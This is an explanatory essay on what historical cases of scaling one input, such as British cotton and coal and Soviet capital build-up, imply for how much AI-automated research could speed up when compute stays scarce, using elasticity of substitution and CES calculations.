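# When one input to production is scaled up and the others are not: historical cases and what they imply for AI research

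## The question and how a historical case can answer it

In economics, an input is anything used to produce something, such as labor, machines, land, data, or computing power. Inputs usually grow roughly together, since a firm that hires twice as many people soon needs more machines for them. Occasionally one input grows rapidly while the others barely change. The effect on output then depends on how far the abundant input can substitute for the scarce ones.

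Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about such cases because AI research may be turning into one. The research requires cognitive labor, which is thinking done by people or AI systems, and experimental compute, which is the computing power a developer uses to run research experiments. AI systems could make cognitive labor abundant very quickly, while compute can grow only as fast as chip factories and power supplies allow. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the dispute over what would follow. Some experts expect several years of progress in a single year. Others expect the shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, to slow progress.

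In the April 2025 interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Dwarkesh Patel asked for a historical case in which some odd constraint had skewed production toward one input while others that had always mattered lagged, and "breakneck progress" had followed anyway. His guests were the writer Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project. They had just published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, though he said he was "just extemporizing". Before it, he said, people, farms, houses and technology all grew together; afterwards capital grew much faster than population. That suggestion can be tested against British records of cotton, coal and capital.

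Patel asked because friends at the AI companies had told him that a core team of 20 to 30 people was making the main algorithmic discoveries. He argued that if adding people were so valuable, Google would have moved its best people from across the company onto the problem. Kokotajlo granted much of this. He said that a million AI researchers working in parallel would run into massive diminishing returns, and that the things that still mattered would be compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing the right experiments and learning from them.

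In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel put the question again to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. This time he imagined a country at war that needs more bombers and has run out of aluminum. Erdil thought this was a poor test because the country could build aircraft from a worse metal and burn more fuel. He expected labor and capital to be much harder to swap for one another, like an army's leadership and its soldiers, since a superbly led army of 100 does not get very far. Besiroglu said that good precedents are scarce because scaling one input far ahead of the others is usually wasteful, so people rarely do it, and that without such cases nobody can tell how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

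### The speed-ups at stake

The numbers behind Patel's question come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. It measures speed with a progress multiplier, which is 5 if one week of research with AI help achieves what would take five weeks without it. The multiplier applies to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in AI methods that give the same capability for less computing power. The forecast puts the multiplier at 5 once AI systems can do all the coding in AI research, and at 25 once they can do the whole job of the best human researcher. Compute would keep growing at its usual pace, so a fivefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would make overall AI progress only about 2.5 times faster, as Kokotajlo told Patel.

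The factor of 5 already includes a large allowance for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, but that researchers must still wait for experiments to finish, argue over the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain in their estimate therefore comes from using compute better. They estimate factors of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating compute on the most urgent project, 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from wasting less on bugs and overlong runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from testing more variables at once. They also make a small deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share. The product is 5.8, and they settled on 5.

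The 25 rests mostly on thin surveys. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers guessed that with a tenth of their compute they would work at a median of 60 percent of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40 percent for work at the leading companies and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who work 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own thinking, so they would progress at 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times the old speed. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies that by a guessed factor of 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. After a discount for lack of diversity, the total is about 26. Multiplying a list of separate gains gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. They described the 5 as "just a guess" and later added a warning that the whole forecast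 relies heavily on intuition.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how demanding these multipliers are. It covers a job made up of separate tasks, none of which can replace another. If a fraction f of the work becomes almost instantaneous, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times faster. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this rule as a deliberately conservative assumption. Under the rule, a multiplier of 5 requires AI to take over 80 percent of the research process, measured by the time it used to take, and a multiplier of 25 requires 96 percent. Waiting for experiments counts as part of the process, so if waiting makes up a tenth of the original time and nobody can shorten it, the multiplier cannot exceed 10.

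Some acceleration has since occurred. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the AI developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. That put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a factor of two is far below 25, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the curve bends between them.

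### The examples people have proposed

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noticed the lack of precedents well before Patel did. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he described two views. One is that more thinkers make more discoveries, and ten times the cognitive labor speeds up progress a great deal. The other, which he had heard from many economists, is that something else soon becomes scarce. In its extreme form, this view holds that no amount of thinking could make progress more than two or three times faster. Davidson considered a tenfold speed-up a real possibility and gave reasons why abundant thinkers might get around a shortage of compute. The history of AI research can test those reasons. He did not claim to know which view was right. To settle the question, one would want a field that received a huge amount of cognitive labor while its other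 inputs stayed constant, and an accurate measurement of how much the field sped up. He said there had not been many such cases.

When the transcript appeared on a forum, a reader replied with three candidates and a set of figures that the AI model Claude 3.5 had estimated.

Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project that began in 2007, was one of them. It asked volunteers to sort photographs of galaxies by shape, and more than 250,000 people classified about 900,000 galaxies in less than a year. Claude estimated that this sped up classification by 10 to 20 times and the study of galaxy shapes as a whole by 2 to 3 times. The reader also pointed to the several thousand physicists and mathematicians who went into finance in the 1980s and 1990s, with an estimated speed-up of 3 to 5 times for quantitative finance overall. The last candidate was the growth of university computer science departments in the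 1960s and 1970s, with an estimated speed-up of 3 to 4 times.

Davidson liked the first two as reference points, with reservations. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers were working through a backlog of unexamined photographs. He thought AI systems might do something similar with the results of past AI experiments. In finance, the amount of data stayed roughly constant while the brainpower rose, but finance may have unusually abundant data. He found the computer science example much weaker, because the departments were presumably also getting more computers, and because proving something about an algorithm takes little besides thought.

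Davidson could not use the speed-up figures. He wrote that none of the examples had a measure of the change in overall progress "that isn't completely made up", and he was right, because Claude had produced the multipliers without basing them on any series of discoveries. In the Galaxy Zoo example, the count of classified galaxies certainly went up, but it does not measure how much faster astronomers came to understand galaxies. A historical case has to supply evidence for the step from the first quantity to the second, here from "10 to 20" down to "2 to 3". Davidson suggested listing the achievements of each period and asking experts to judge them. He also noted that none of the influxes came near the scale of the one that AI might bring, though he thought that a threefold gain from a mild influx, if real, would make a tenfold gain from a huge one more believable.

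However, the same reader observed that academics and open-source programmers who work on language models contribute relatively little progress, even though, by the reader's rough estimate, they outnumber the staff of the top AI companies by thousands to one. This is presumably because they lack the compute.

### Substitutes, complements and the ceiling

In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps a lot and a third helps somewhat, but a tenth mostly waits for the oven. Economists say an input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. How fast the returns diminish depends on how the inputs relate to each other. Bakers and ovens are complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because either can largely replace the other. When inputs are complements, the scarce one is a bottleneck,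 meaning that it limits output no matter how much of the others the owner adds.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures this. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is large, producers switch easily, and if it is zero, they use the same proportions whatever the price. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the measure to research compute and cognitive labor. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Economists call the intermediate case, σ = 1, Cobb-Douglas.

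To get from σ to a speed-up one needs a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. The usual choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, L is labor, K is the other input (machines in a factory, compute in AI research), and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much K counts. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows without limit. The labor term drops out, and output approaches α^(1/ρ) × K. This is the ceiling on output when only labor is added. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

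Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5) and start at one unit each, and labor then rises 100 times while K stays at 1. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to √(KL), so output rises 10 times. At σ = 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and 100^ρ is about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and 0.70 to the power −5 is about 6, so output rises about 6 times. At σ = 0.71, where ρ is −0.4, it rises about 4 times. The table extends the calculation to higher and lower values of σ.

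| Labor multiplied by | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.83 | Output at σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| without limit | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that takes Y to be the pace of progress in AI software, considers the ceilings of 32 and just under 6. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labor and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of between 2 and about 100. One of these estimates, from Oberfield and Raval (2014), is a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing.

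The multiplier of 25 fits this table fairly well. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their automated researchers as 30 times as many as the human staff and 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labor. With equal weights, the formula gives a speed-up of 30 at σ = 1, about 10 at σ = 0.83 and just under 5 at σ = 0.71. Their factors for speed and numbers, 7 and 3, multiply to 21, so they are in effect assuming a σ between 0.83 and 1, well above the manufacturing figure. They then adjust up for better researchers and down for the researchers' similarity to one another to reach 25.

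In the top row of the table, where labor doubles, the three columns differ by about two percent, and no historical statistics are good enough to detect that. According to Forethought, most estimates of σ come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. The formula extrapolates those estimates across several further powers of ten, where nobody has tested it. A historical case is therefore informative if the scaled input rose ten or a hundred times relative to the others. For the same reason, the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace does not favor any of the three columns unless one also knows how much effective labor rose.

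The height of a ceiling calculated this way depends heavily on the weights given to the inputs. At σ = 0.83, giving compute 70 percent of the weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, and giving it 30 percent raises the ceiling to about 410. Somebody who knows σ exactly but has only a vague idea of the weights therefore still knows very little about the greatest possible speed-up. Forethought treats the weight parameter, α, as less important than σ, which is fair if the question is whether a ceiling exists, since that depends on σ alone.

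The other caution is that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods than over a year or two. Forethought cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that the added workers at first have to use the old machines and methods, and people later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Our bakery would eventually switch to methods that need many workers and little use of the oven. If Jones is right, the same case can look like a hard bottleneck after two years and like easy substitution after thirty. No one knows how long AI systems would take to reorganize research around themselves. Forethought suggests it could take days or weeks, which would be far faster than any reorganization on record.

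### More output and faster progress

More output from a factory means more goods, but more output from research means technology that improves faster. With a hundred times the labor, a cotton mill might spin four times as much yarn per year, and its output stays at that level until some input grows again. If researchers make four times as many equally good improvements each year, the growth rate of the technology itself rises, so the gap between the old path and the new one widens every year. An "output" of 4 in the CES table therefore means four times the yarn for a mill and four times the speed of progress for research, and only the latter resembles what the AI forecasters have in mind.

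The higher growth rate lasts only as long as the same effort keeps yielding the same proportional improvement, and often it does not. Researchers take the easy ideas first, and those that remain need longer training, bigger experiments or more failed attempts. But past discoveries also serve as tools for making new ones. Besiroglu, speaking to Patel, called the first effect low-hanging fruit and the second the "shoulders of giants". Economists can estimate the net effect of the two. If ideas get harder to find on net, research productivity (the rate of progress divided by the effort behind it) falls over time.

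Suppose each doubling of a technology takes twice as much research as the one before, and a field increases its staff tenfold overnight with no bottlenecks. Progress is ten times faster at first, but by the time the technology is ten times better, its growth rate has fallen back to what it was before the new staff arrived. This takes slightly less time than the old staff would have needed for the next doubling. The field gains a great deal from this jump, but it does not get years of much faster progress.

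In AI research, improved AI could undo this by supplying more researchers. In a toy example from Davidson, one AI worker writes three papers in three months, and the papers double the efficiency with which AI runs, so the same hardware now supports two workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months and progress speeds up, even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. The break-even point is six papers, which would again take three months.

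Professional forecasters have missed these distinctions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, admitted in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its earlier model of when AI would automate coding had implicitly assumed that software efficiency never gets harder to improve. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The model also counted only labor, not experimental compute. Adding compute made the forecast date about a year later, and correcting for diminishing returns was part of another change that added about two years.

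When a field gains many more researchers but progresses no faster than before, the cause may be a bottleneck in another input, or ideas may have become harder to find. Timing helps to tell these apart, because a bottleneck holds progress back as soon as the new researchers arrive, while ideas get harder only as the field advances. It also helps if the scarce input later became plentiful, because progress should then have sped up if the cause was a bottleneck, but not necessarily if the easy ideas had run out.

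### What to ask of each case

These considerations lead to five questions.

- **How many-fold did the scaled input rise, and over how long?** A doubling cannot distinguish a low ceiling from none. The length of time shows whether people had a chance to invent methods that used the abundant input well.
- **What stayed scarce?** Some other input has to have grown much more slowly, or the case is merely one of general expansion. It also matters whether anyone could have bought more of it, as with machines, or hardly at all, as with land.
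- **How fast did output or knowledge grow before and after?** For goods the useful comparison is between the rise in output and the rise in the input. For research it is between two rates of progress, and both need to come from records that somebody kept for another purpose than proving the point.
- **Did the bottleneck later go away?** If it did, what happened next is often the best evidence that it had been one.
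- **What else changed?** Wars, new markets, better education and unrelated inventions can all raise output while one input is rising. Economists often look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs together. Growth in TFP is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain, and if it accounts for most of the rise, the scaled input may deserve little of the credit.

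Ten cases allow at least partial answers. They are British industrialization, investment in the Soviet Union and Singapore, nitrogen fertilizer, computers in the wider economy, drug discovery, the improvement of computer chips, sudden changes in the supply of scientists and research money, mathematics with AI, and AI research at two stages of its history. They are useful because someone measured the inputs and the results, and because they differ in what was abundant and what was scarce.

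The ten cases are not a random sample, and the selection probably biases the results in both directions. Besiroglu's remark about waste implies that owners stop adding an input once adding more is no longer worthwhile. The inputs that rose a hundredfold are therefore likely to be ones that substituted unusually well for the rest, or that became so cheap that a poor return was good enough. But economists like puzzles, and a field that used ever more money or computing power with little result attracts more study than one that responded as expected. A count of how many of the ten sped up would therefore mean very little. The size of each speed-up matters more, as does whether the thing that stayed scarce in each case resembles experimental compute.

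## Cotton, coal and capital in the British Industrial Revolution

During the Industrial Revolution, between the 1760s and the 1830s, British manufacturers moved cotton spinning from cottages into factories, ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke made from coal, and James Watt and others turned the steam engine from a mine pump into a general source of power. British statistics allow a check on both parts of Kokotajlo's suggestion to Patel, that capital (buildings, machines and other durable goods used in production) grew faster than population and that economic growth accelerated.

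### Capital per worker

Capital did outgrow labor, but hardly at all before 1830. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated British growth from a large Bank of England dataset. These are his results, in percent per year:

| Period | Output | Capital | Hours worked | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
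| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Compounded, these rates imply that capital grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 1760 and 1830 and hours worked by about 2.2, so capital per hour worked rose only about 15 percent. It then more than doubled between 1830 and 1873. Over the whole 113 years it grew by a factor of about 2.6, which is too little to distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

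Labor was not fixed either. Population growth tripled, from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). England's population rose from a little over 6 million in 1760 to more than 21 million in 1871. Over the period, capital grew about eightfold and output about sevenfold. Capital and output tend to grow at similar rates in an economy that invests a steady share of its income, whatever makes it grow, so the extra capital may have been a result of growth as much as a cause.

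Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much each input contributed to growth. They multiply the growth of each input by its share of national income, add up the results, subtract the total from output growth, and call the remainder TFP. Between 1830 and 1856, capital per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and capital received about 35 percent of income, so capital accounts for 0.65 percentage points of the 1.11 percent annual growth in output per hour. The other 0.46 points are TFP. From 1856 to 1873, the period of fastest growth, TFP accounts for about two thirds of the growth in output per hour. The method assumes that σ is 1, so it cannot show how easily capital replaced labor.

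Economic historians once thought that productivity had risen much faster. In 1981 Charles Feinstein put TFP growth at 1.3 percent a year for the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut this to 0.35 percent in 1992, mainly because earlier estimates had given the booming cotton industry too much weight and had adjusted poorly for price changes. The later figure in the table is 0.19 percent.

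*Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) checked the low estimates by adding up the growth of wages, profits and rents. If an economy gets more out of the same inputs, somebody must receive the gain as one of these payments. The paper again found slow progress, with a modest acceleration after 1800. Crafts later used the same approach and got 0.54 percent for 1800–1830 and 0.83 percent for 1830–1860, somewhat above his estimates from quantities. The data are too weak to make the second decimal place reliable. The figures for hours are especially uncertain, and one alternative series would make output per hour fall between 1760 and 1800.

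Whether this growth was breakneck depends on which dates one compares. TFP growth in 1856–1873 was about nine times the rate before 1760 and lasted for 17 years, which meets the standard of several times faster for years on end. But it came nearly a century after Watt's patent of 1769, and the rate then fell by half. There was no such jump in the classic period of the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker rose 16 percent in the 50 years after 1770, and by 1860 it was 64 percent above its 1770 level. Most people alive at the time would have had trouble noticing the change in the average, but cotton workers in Lancashire would have seen a clear change in their own industry.

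### Cotton

Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of British workers, as Crafts notes, so an industry could grow quickly without much effect on the national figures, as cotton did. According to David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus*, Britain imported about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760, 22 million in 1787 and 366 million in 1837. Imports doubled roughly every 11 years over that period.

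The best-known machines were for spinning, which draws loose fibers out into a thread and twists them for strength. A hand spinner makes one thread at a time. Samuel Crompton's mule, finished in 1779, had rollers that drew out the fibers and a moving carriage that stretched and twisted dozens of threads at once. Harold Catling, an engineer who wrote a history of the mule, estimated that a hand spinner in India needed more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By his estimates, the same amount took about 2,000 hours on Crompton's mule and about 300 on the larger, partly powered mules of the mid-1790s. It took 135 hours on Richard Roberts's self-acting mule of around 1825, which also moved the carriage back and wound up the thread by itself.

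The self-acting mule cut the hours needed to spin the yarn by a factor of about 370 compared with hand spinning. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the figures are for fine yarn, which is very slow to spin by hand, and leave out the hours of the people who built the mules and dug the coal. But even the improvement from Crompton's first mule to Roberts's was fifteenfold in 45 years. Spinning capacity is therefore an input that grew enough to make the case informative.

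Cheap yarn is of limited use without people to weave it. By a common estimate, one weaver at a hand loom used up the yarn of at least four hand spinners. If spinning was therefore four fifths of the labor in a piece of cloth, then by Amdahl's law, the cloth made per worker could rise only fivefold until weaving itself improved, even if spinning took no labor. Merchants could still sell more cloth by finding more weavers, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their pay reflected their scarcity, at least for a time. Crafts cites weekly earnings of 75 pence in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805, although part of the increase was due to wartime inflation.

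Weaving took much longer to mechanise than spinning. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, six years after the mule appeared, but the early machines broke threads and stopped often. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. After many small improvements, it had around 100,000 by 1833. Handloom weavers had done the extra weaving in the meantime, and many lost their living once the power loom worked well. Their pay had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 of them were left by 1850.

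The mills also needed raw cotton, which does not grow in Britain. The variety that grew well across the American South had sticky seeds, and a worker could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a drum of wire teeth that pulled the fibers through a grid too narrow for the seeds, raised this to about 50 pounds. Land and the labor to plant and pick cotton then limited production, and no machine picked cotton on any scale until the twentieth century. Planters got the labor through slavery. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders and traders forced roughly a million of them to move from the older states to the cotton regions. The US government expelled Native American nations from much of the land.

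As Britain's cotton industry grew, the land and field labor that supplied it also expanded enormously, but on the other side of the Atlantic. A historian who looked only at Lancashire could therefore wrongly conclude that scaling up one input had been enough to raise output. Cotton grew as fast as it did because the industry was small relative to the world economy, and could draw on weavers from the rest of Britain and on the land and forced labor of another continent. A whole economy cannot draw on outside inputs so easily.

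### Coal and the shortage of land

Land was the scarce input for the British economy as a whole. Before coal came into wide use, land had to supply nearly everything: food, wool and flax for clothing, fodder for horses, and wood for heating and smelting. The historian E. A. Wrigley called this an organic economy. A growing population needed more of all these things, but they competed for the same land, since an acre of woodland could not also grow wheat.

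An acre of managed woodland yields, very roughly, as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. Wrigley used such a conversion to estimate how much woodland would have been needed to replace British coal, and Kenneth Pomeranz adopted the result in *The Great Divergence* (2000). For about 1815, the estimate was 15 million acres, nearly half the area of England. Pomeranz added a similar estimate for American cotton. To replace it with wool in 1830, Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of extra pasture for sheep. These estimates show that Britain could not have produced the same energy and fiber by using its own farmland differently. They don't measure how much poorer Britain would have been without coal and cotton, since people without coal would have burned less fuel, imported timber and built more water wheels.

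Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to measure how much the land shortage eased. They estimated that a one percent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29 percent in 1860. These estimates imply that doubling both labor and capital on the same land would have raised output by 38 percent in the earlier period and 64 percent in 1860.

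Land's falling importance reduces how much of the growth one attributes to productivity. If land had kept its old importance, productivity would have had to grow by 16 percent per decade after 1800 to explain why wages rose while the population exploded. With land's importance falling, 5 percent per decade is enough. Most of what the simpler calculation attributes to invention, the more detailed one attributes to an escape from the land bottleneck. That escape itself required inventions such as the steam engine, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two descriptions depends on how detailed a model one wants.

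Their estimate depends on rents. Landowners' rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labor and capital grew fast, which in the model implies that land had become less important. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change to steam power, but Londoners were heating their houses with coal long before Watt, and imported grain and cotton also reduced the demand for British land. The starting value of 0.54 is debatable too. Landowners received only about 22 percent of national income in 1770, so growth accounts that weight land by its share of income, such as Crafts's, give it less than half as much influence. The two figures can be reconciled if land and labor were complements, because land's elasticity then exceeds its income share.

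Wages offer some support for the idea of an escape. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could absorb population growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in real wages. By 1820 Britain had about 35 percent more people than growth at that rate would have produced, and on the old pattern real wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Instead, real earnings rose by about 12 percent from 1770 to 1820, which was poor by modern standards but remarkable by those of 1600.

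Coal replaced only some uses of land. It heated houses, smelted iron and eventually pulled trains, but it could not supply food or fiber. This partial replacement was enough for Britain because it could import both. For AI research, this suggests asking which functions of experimental compute something else could perform, and not only whether cognitive labor can replace compute in general.

### The "horsepower explosion"

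Besiroglu drew a different lesson from the period, telling Patel that speaking of an intelligence explosion is "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did increase drastically, he said, but at about the same time farming, transport, law and finance changed and people moved to cities, and these changes may have been equally important. He expects AI to transform the economy in the same way, with very smart systems as one part among many.

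Steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830, when only about 165,000 horsepower of steam engines were in use. Crafts reports estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, and 0.41 points from 1850 to 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and high-pressure engines, which used less coal, did not become common until the second half of the century. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth began much earlier than steam's contribution, in about 1600, and ran at 2 percent per decade for the next two centuries.

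The sectors Besiroglu lists may not all have been advancing together. Crafts and Harley's work implies that productivity gains were heavily concentrated in cotton, iron and a few other industries, and Crafts thinks agriculture and most services apart from transport were largely untouched by the new technology. The economist Peter Temin disagreed because Britain kept exporting other manufactures. He argued that it would have ended up importing most of them if only a few industries had improved. Crafts and Harley responded with a model in which Britain could still export a wide range of manufactures when only a few industries had improved, though Antràs and Voth observe that the model has some puzzling implications.

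The best reply to Besiroglu is that one of the changes that look simultaneous may have driven the others. When one input becomes very cheap, the inputs used with it become more valuable, and people have a reason to supply more of them or invent substitutes. On this view, the many other changes between 1760 and 1870 do not count against the importance of spinning machines or steam, because many of them may be consequences of those inventions. Cheap AI labor might similarly lead people to supply more chips, build more power stations and find better ways of running experiments.

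Cotton fits this reply well. The mule made weavers scarce, which raised their pay, drew tens of thousands of people into weaving, and gave inventors a reason to keep working on the power loom. Demand from the mills made cotton profitable in the American South, which gave the cotton gin its value. Patents suggest a similar sequence in British industry generally, with major inventions coming early and many lesser ones following. Crafts cites a study of patents from 1702 to 1841 which found that half of the most important ones dated from before 1795, while half of all patents came after 1823.

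But the history of cotton also supports Besiroglu on timing, which matters most for a fast takeoff. The gin came 14 years after the mule, weavers' pay peaked about 26 years after it, and power looms took around 50 years to become common. The cotton industry depended on things it did not create. The growth of Britain's population, its coal seams and the existence of slavery in America all had other causes, and with less of any of them the same machines would have achieved less.

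Forecasters who expect faster results from AI have some support, because AI systems that do research could work directly on whatever was holding them back, whereas cheap yarn could not help anyone design a loom. This could shorten AI's equivalent of the decades of tinkering between Cartwright's patent and a reliable loom. It would help less with the parts of research that resemble growing cotton, where more output required more land and another season.

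## Capital accumulation in the Soviet Union and Singapore

Soviet capital per worker grew about ninefold in the 35 years after 1950, because the state controlled how much of the country's output was invested and kept the share very high. British capital per hour worked took 113 years to grow by a factor of 2.6. Few whole economies have added so much of one input relative to another, so the Soviet Union is a better case than Britain for testing whether output hits a limit when one input is scaled up. Capital was abundant and labor scarce, the reverse of what forecasters expect in AI research, but the elasticity of substitution, σ, applies in both directions. Singapore built up capital about as fast from the 1960s, and its economy did not stall.

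### The end of spare labor

Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reports growth rates that the economist Gur Ofer compiled. They are in percent per year and leave out the 1940s because of the war:

| Period | Output | Capital | Labor | Land | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1940 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1950–1960 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
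| 1970–1975 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1975–1980 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1980–1985 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At these rates, capital grew by a factor of about 15 from 1950 to 1985, labor by about 1.6 and output by about 4.4. Output per ruble of capital therefore fell by more than two-thirds.

When the first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, the Soviet Union had little capital and a large rural population. Allen regards part of that population as surplus, meaning that many people could have left the farms without much loss of output. The government raised investment from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent by the mid-1930s, and the capital stock nearly tripled by 1940. Millions of people moved from farms to factories in these years and total employment rose by almost half, so labor was not fixed. Because new factories could find workers, capital was the bottleneck,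 and adding it raised output.

Allen used simulations to find out which policies had produced the new capital. The capital stock outside agriculture was worth 136 billion rubles in 1928. If firms had hired only workers whose output covered their wages, and investment had followed the pattern of the 1920s, the stock would have reached only 163 billion by 1939. Using far more of the steel and machinery to make more steel and machinery raises this to 259 billion. Adding "soft budgets", meaning bank credit for any firm with an output target, raises it to 318 billion because firms then hire people who would otherwise have been idle. The forced collectivization of farms, which led to a famine that killed millions, adds the least in the model, bringing the total to 344 billion, almost exactly the actual figure.

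By about 1970 the Soviet Union had run out of spare labor. The share of first-shift factory jobs that were unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. In the 1970s, a research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported that 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital stood unused for lack of workers.

### Diminishing returns to capital

Soviet growth was already slowing in the 1950s and 1960s, and many specialists blamed poor technology. Their productivity calculations assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, was 1. Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, instead estimated σ from Soviet data, using a CES function, and got 0.403. With σ that low, he found no evidence that productivity growth had fallen. Growth had slowed because the country kept adding machines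 to a labor force that could make less and less use of them.

Weitzman's estimate, with a weight of 0.639 on capital, gives this formula for output when technology stays the same:

Y = [0.639K^(−1.48) + 0.361L^(−1.48)]^(−1/1.48)

Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labor, which produce one unit of output. If capital alone doubles, K^(−1.48) falls to 0.358, and the sum in the brackets is 0.639 × 0.358 + 0.361, or 0.590. Raising this to the power −1/1.48 gives an output of 1.43. The table continues the doubling and shows the marginal product of capital at each stage, which is the extra output per unit of capital from a small increase in capital.

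| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Gain from the last doubling | Output added per extra unit of capital | Output per worker if σ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 43% | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 21% | 0.08 | 2.42 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 9% | 0.02 | 3.78 |
| without limit | 1.99 | – | 0 | no ceiling |

After capital doubles three times, an extra machine adds about a thirty-sixth of what it added at the start. If σ were 1, it would still add almost half. On Weitzman's curve, adding capital alone can at most double an economy's output, and most of that gain comes from the first two doublings of capital.

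Allen tested how much of Soviet growth this curve could explain. He combined it with actual investment rates and population growth, left out the war, and calculated output per head from 1928 onward. His figure for 1989 was within 10 percent of the true one, and the calculation reproduced the early boom and the later slowdown.

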